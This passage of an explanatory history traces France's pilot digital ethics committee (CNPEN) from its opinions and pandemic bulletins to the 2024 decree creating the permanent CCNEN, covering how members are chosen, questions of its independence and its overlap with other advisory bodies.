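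The pilot committee's report to the CCNE was due in early 2021. None of the three opinions was ready by then, though this was not formally their deadline. Any assessment of the experiment at that point would have had to rely mainly on the committee's work on the pandemic, which had taken up much of its first year. The CNPEN's presentation of February 2020 gave a looser timetable of "the next two years". The opinions on vehicles and chatbots were ready within that time, but the one on diagnosis was almost a year late.

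Working with the CCNE may have slowed the medical opinion, since two full committees had to agree on one text. Their joint work did not always take years, however. They had produced a bulletin on telemedicine by July 2020, though it was shorter and dealt with an immediate problem.

Lawmakers had meanwhile moved ahead on all three subjects. The government settled the criminal liability of drivers and manufacturers five weeks before the vehicle opinion. The European Commission proposed its regulation on AI almost seven months before the chatbot opinion. The medical opinion came 17 months after the bioethics law of August 2021, which, as Le Quotidien du Médecin noted, had already dealt with informing patients about the use of AI. The committee could still influence the European negotiations and the decrees implementing the French laws, but on some of the questions from 2019 it was commenting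 on decisions that others had already made.

### What the choice of subjects left out

Three concrete applications suited a new committee because its members could check promises against evidence, as they did with the energy use of vehicles and with Watson Health, and address their advice to particular manufacturers and authorities. They could also develop a common position from separate cases. In both the vehicle and chatbot opinions, for example, the committee insisted on describing machines in different terms from people, so that responsibility would stay with designers, manufacturers and users.

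The choice left out two subjects on Villani's list, autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance by the state. In the three referrals, companies make the technology and the state mainly regulates, promotes or pays for it. The state itself uses weapons and surveillance, so an independent committee might have had to tell the government that created it to stop doing something.

In its opinion on vehicles, the committee warned that vehicle data, combined with data from other sensors, could gradually lead to general and permanent monitoring. It also wanted public authorities to be able to lock or move a vehicle remotely only for specific purposes and within a precise legal framework. The committee had no similar occasion to discuss weapons. It had dismissed talk of a car's "decision to kill" as misleading, but the question would have been harder to dismiss for weapons.

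The committee could still take up these questions under the letter, because Philippe had asked it to work on the three subjects "in particular" and it could choose others on its own initiative. But the government expected answers only on chatbots, vehicles and diagnosis, and those alone took a committee of volunteers with one drafter three and a half years.

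## From pilot to permanent committee

The pilot committee's remaining task was to prepare for a permanent one. Its report to Delfraissy was due in early 2021, before the CCNE made its recommendations. The committee therefore had little more than a year to show that the idea worked, and France went into lockdown about three months into that period.

### The pandemic as a test

In *Réflexions et points d'alerte sur les enjeux d'éthique du numérique* (2020), the first of three bulletins on the COVID-19 crisis, the CNPEN's members acknowledged that ethical reflection takes time. They took up the subject anyway, on their own initiative, because people suddenly depended on digital tools for work, school, medical care and contact with their families.

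The first bulletin, of 7 April 2020, dealt with solidarity and with the digital tracking of people. On solidarity, the committee advised telecoms operators to lift the limits on cheap subscriptions during the crisis, and public services to keep telephone helplines staffed by people. It also advised care homes to have someone help residents who consented to talk to their relatives by video. On tracking, it wanted any scheme to be voluntary and to collect as little data as possible, with regular democratic checks on whether it was still needed.

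The second bulletin was about misinformation. Célia Zolynski, a law professor who helped draft it, noted that online platforms were relying more on automatic moderation because their moderators were working from home. She worried that this would outlast the crisis. The third bulletin listed 17 points to watch in telemedicine, covering medical confidentiality and the risk of weakening the solidarity on which the French health system is based.

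The ministers' referral of 30 April 2020 was a harder test, because the government was about to act. The committee answered two weeks later, focusing on contact-tracing apps and on SI-DEP and Contact Covid, the national databases for test results and for patients' contacts. It advised that these tools could only support a wider health strategy and must not lead to discrimination. It also proposed a single committee to monitor the ethical, legal and social problems they caused.

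The members had different concerns about the apps. In exchanges that the CCNE printed in its report for 2019 and 2020, Gwendal Le Grand of the CNIL called a list of everyone a person had met a fairly serious intrusion into privacy that only the protection of health could justify. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia thought that protecting life mattered more than privacy, but doubted whether the technology would work. Raja Chatila, a roboticist, feared that people would get used to such tools and use them again in the next crisis, whether or not it concerned health.

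Delfraissy later wrote, in his foreword to the book by Germain and colleagues, that the committee's "precious" advice during the pandemic showed the need for such a body. His view is weak evidence because he had set up the committee himself. The fact that ministers chose to consult it is stronger evidence, but Delfraissy cited no decision that its advice had changed.

According to the CCNE, the pandemic and the unexpected referrals of 2020 pushed the opinions on the Prime Minister's three subjects back to early 2021. All three came out even later. The pandemic explains the first postponement, but probably not all of the later ones. The draft on driverless vehicles, for example, had already reached the full committee by the end of 2020.

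### The proposal and the manifesto

The committee was now due to give Delfraissy its proposal in May 2021. The CCNE said the proposal would cover how to make "reflection on digital ethics" permanent in France, which did not necessarily mean a permanent committee. In the same report, Delfraissy wrote that it would soon be time to draw lessons from the pilot and decide its future.

The members had already called for national advisory committees on digital ethics and AI, coordinated by a European committee, in their reply to the European Commission's 2020 consultation on AI. They made their case to the public in the CCNE's *Manifesto for digital ethics*, which also appears at the end of their 2022 book.

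The members argued mainly that digital ethics differs from bioethics. Ethical questions about science may concern particular moments of life, such as procreation or death, but digital technology raises them at any moment of the day. It also raises political questions, because large technology companies compete with states and encroach on democratic decisions. The members concluded that France needed an independent national committee to coordinate the discussion and help people judge for themselves. They added, from their own experience, that the committee's work should be accessible to the public, visible and useful.

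The manifesto makes a good case for treating digital ethics as a separate subject. The need for a separate institution is less clear, because the CCNE's working group had proposed in 2018 that one enlarged committee cover both fields. The manifesto also does not address the new committee's legal form, its budget or how its members would be chosen, which were the pilot's weakest points.

### The committee planned for 2022

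The government seems to have meant to act quickly. The OECD policy database entry *National Consultative Committee on Digital Ethics and AI* gives the permanent committee a start date of 2022. The Prime Minister would have appointed 22 members, including at least a philosopher, a lawyer, a sociologist, an economist and specialists in defence and labour. The estimated budget was under one million a year. The text probably comes from a draft decree, because the words "and artificial intelligence" are still in square brackets in the description of the members.

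No permanent committee started work in 2022. On 9 March 2023, at a ceremony for the CCNE's fortieth anniversary, Delfraissy said that he was waiting for President Emmanuel Macron's proposals on digital ethics. Macron replied by announcing a permanent committee of 33 members, as reported in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Pour les 40 ans du Comité consultatif national d'éthique* (2023). Later that year, Delfraissy told deputies that creating the committee would be one of the challenges of the coming months, according to the Assemblée nationale record. The decree creating it came more than 14 months after Macron's announcement.

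Neither the OECD entry nor the CCNE's accounts give a reason for the delay. The presidential and parliamentary elections of spring 2022 may have played a part. The government also appears to have changed the committee's planned size from 22 members to 33 and finally to 20 plus a president, which suggests that it had trouble deciding who should have a seat.

It had no independent assessment of the pilot to help it decide. According to the OECD entry, last updated in April 2023, nobody had evaluated the initiative.

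Meanwhile, the pilot committee adopted five more opinions between February 2023 and February 2024, bringing its total to nine. The digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, requested the one on generative AI. Inria requested another, on whether scientists who change their name can have it changed in papers they have already published. The members themselves chose facial recognition, which led them to address surveillance, a subject the Prime Minister had left out in 2019. Ganascia, who helped draft that opinion, explained that it was meant neither to condemn nor to glorify the technology.

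### What the decree changed

The government created the Comité consultatif national d'éthique du numérique (CCNEN) by decree on 23 May 2024. A press release in the committee's name, *Création du C.C.N.E. du Numérique* (2024), sets out its composition and powers.

| | Pilot committee (CNPEN) | Permanent committee (CCNEN) |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Prime Minister's letter | Decree, for five years |
| Head | Director, under the aegis of the CCNE | President, appointed by the President of the Republic |
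| Members | 27 at first, with no published appointing authority | 20 besides the president, with a designating authority for each |
| Terms | Not set by the letter | Three years, renewable once |
| Who may refer questions | No published list | The President of the Republic, members of the government, other authorities, higher education institutions and recognised foundations |
| Self-referral | Yes | Yes |
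| Administration and money | Through the CCNE | Through the CCNE |

The CCNE's report for 2023 and 2024 describes the new committee as a lasting structure but gives its duration as five years. The committee will end in May 2029 unless the government extends it. The CCNE, by contrast, has a basis in law, so only parliament could abolish it.

The choice of members is much more open than it was in 2019. The decree of September 2025, published by the Ministère de l'Économie, gives the source of each name:

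- Seven ministers proposed one member each. They were the ministers for digital affairs, internal security, research, labour, health, culture and education.
- Six came from the research world, on the proposal of the academies of science and technology, Inria, the CNRS and the associations of universities and *grandes écoles*.
- The CCNE, the CNIL and the Conseil national du numérique proposed one each.
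- The Economic, Social and Environmental Council and the Defender of Rights, the national ombudsman, each proposed one member from civil society.
- France's highest administrative and judicial courts, the Conseil d'État and the Cour de cassation, each appointed one.

Civil society has only two seats in this arrangement, which went to a judge and the public affairs director of a mutual insurer. The CCNE, by contrast, has had six representatives of associations since the law of 2021.

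At least six of the 20 had sat on the pilot committee: Chatila, Zolynski, Éric Germain, Alexei Grinbaum, Catherine Tessier and Serena Villata. Ministers proposed all of them except Villata. They brought experience to the new committee, but the formal procedure also resulted in the appointment of several people whom Delfraissy had most probably picked informally for the pilot.

Ministers help select the members, which raises the question of independence. The CCNEN's official answer, in *Le Comité consultatif national d'éthique du numérique annonce la nomination* (2025), is that members are unpaid and act independently of the institutions that designate them. At the anniversary, Delfraissy had asked Macron how far the CCNE could stand apart from politics and society. Macron replied that perfect independence would never exist, because a committee could have it only outside society and without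 any democratic legitimacy.

Lawyers use a stricter test of independence. *Autorités administratives indépendantes et libertés*, a review of the year 2025 by Debaets, Palma-Amalric and Schmitz, counts the CCNE among the bodies that call themselves independent but are not on the list of independent authorities in a law of January 2017. The CCNEN's position is weaker still, because its legal basis is a decree and it relies on the CCNE for administration and funding.

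### A late start

In May 2024 the new committee formally existed but had no president or members. The press release said they would be appointed soon, but Macron did not appoint Claude Kirchner as president until 25 February 2025. On 4 September, Prime Minister François Bayrou signed the decree naming the members, by which time a quarter of the committee's five years had passed.

Political instability may explain some of this. Macron dissolved the National Assembly less than three weeks after the decree of May 2024, and France had three prime ministers before the members were in place.

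The pilot had ended with the decree, so for more than 15 months France had no working national committee for digital ethics. Former members of the pilot kept up some of its activity, including a conference with the CCNE in November 2024, but nobody could adopt an opinion. Kirchner was appointed two weeks after the international AI summit that Paris hosted in February 2025.

The CCNEN's *Le Président de la République nomme Claude Kirchner* (2025), which announced the appointment, presented ethics as a "strategic lever" that would help France gain credibility, competitiveness and sovereignty. This differs considerably from the manifesto, whose signatories wanted a committee to bring conflicts between values into the open. Germain had warned in the 2022 book against ethics used as marketing to reassure people. The announcement's aim and the manifesto's can coexist, but they will conflict if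 the committee ever has to advise against a technology that the government wants to promote.

The CCNEN's first opinion appeared on 7 April 2026. It is number 10 in the series the pilot committee began and number 150 in the CCNE's. In their press release, *Interfaces cerveau-machine et autres neurotechnologies numériques* (2026), the CCNE and CCNEN recommended banning invasive brain devices except for medical purposes. They also wanted the law to treat data from the nervous system as sensitive personal data, and they wanted employers not to use it to discriminate.

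The CCNE's declaration on young people and social networks, *Les jeunes face aux réseaux sociaux* (2026), had come out six weeks earlier. It was probably a joint text as well, since it ends with a notice about each committee.

Much of this programme dates from the pilot. In 2021 the pilot committee listed seven more subjects for possible opinions, and it dealt with two of them, health data platforms and facial recognition. The CCNE's report for 2023 and 2024 includes the other five in its plans for the CCNEN: justice, social networks, remote work and education, cybersecurity, and brain-machine interfaces. The two committees formed their joint group on brain-machine interfaces in June 2024, before the CCNEN had any members. As of April 2026, the CCNEN had not issued an opinion of its own on a subject outside health, although covering such subjects was the original reason for having a separate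 committee.

### The AI and Digital Council and other neighbours

The government also has a general advisory body on digital policy, the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique, or AI and Digital Council. In 2025 it replaced the Conseil national du numérique, created in 2011. According to the Direction interministérielle de la transformation publique, the government department for administrative reform, the council also informs public debate and helps define France's positions in Europe and abroad.

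The two bodies differ most clearly in what they are supposed to produce. The AI and Digital Council promises concrete proposals for upcoming political choices, and its programme for 2025 to 2027 includes jobs, competitiveness and support for businesses. The CCNEN is supposed to examine the values at stake and how they conflict. On children's use of social networks, for example, the council might advise which rule France should support in Brussels, while the CCNEN would consider how to weigh a child's protection against privacy and freedom.

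In practice the two bodies' subjects overlap a good deal. The urgent priorities in the CCNE's plans for the new committee were young people, democracy and the environment, all of which are also in the council's programme. Both bodies are advisory, call themselves independent and aim to inform the public.

There are many other ethics committees, including those of the armed forces and of research bodies such as Inria. The education ministry has one for data and digital tools in schools, and presented its members in *Biographies des membres du Comité d'éthique* (Ministère de l'Éducation nationale, 2026). Dauchet, who wanted one body to coordinate the debate, had remarked in the book by Germain and colleagues that digital ethics committees were multiplying, with varying success. At the anniversary in 2023, Delfraissy asked his audience not to confine ethics to committees, however prestigious.

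The decree partly follows Dauchet's reasoning by having the CCNE, the CNIL and the digital council each propose a member of the CCNEN. Emmanuel Didier, the CCNE's choice, sits on both ethics committees, as Villani had suggested some members should. These links let the bodies keep each other informed but do not settle which should take up a subject that several could claim.
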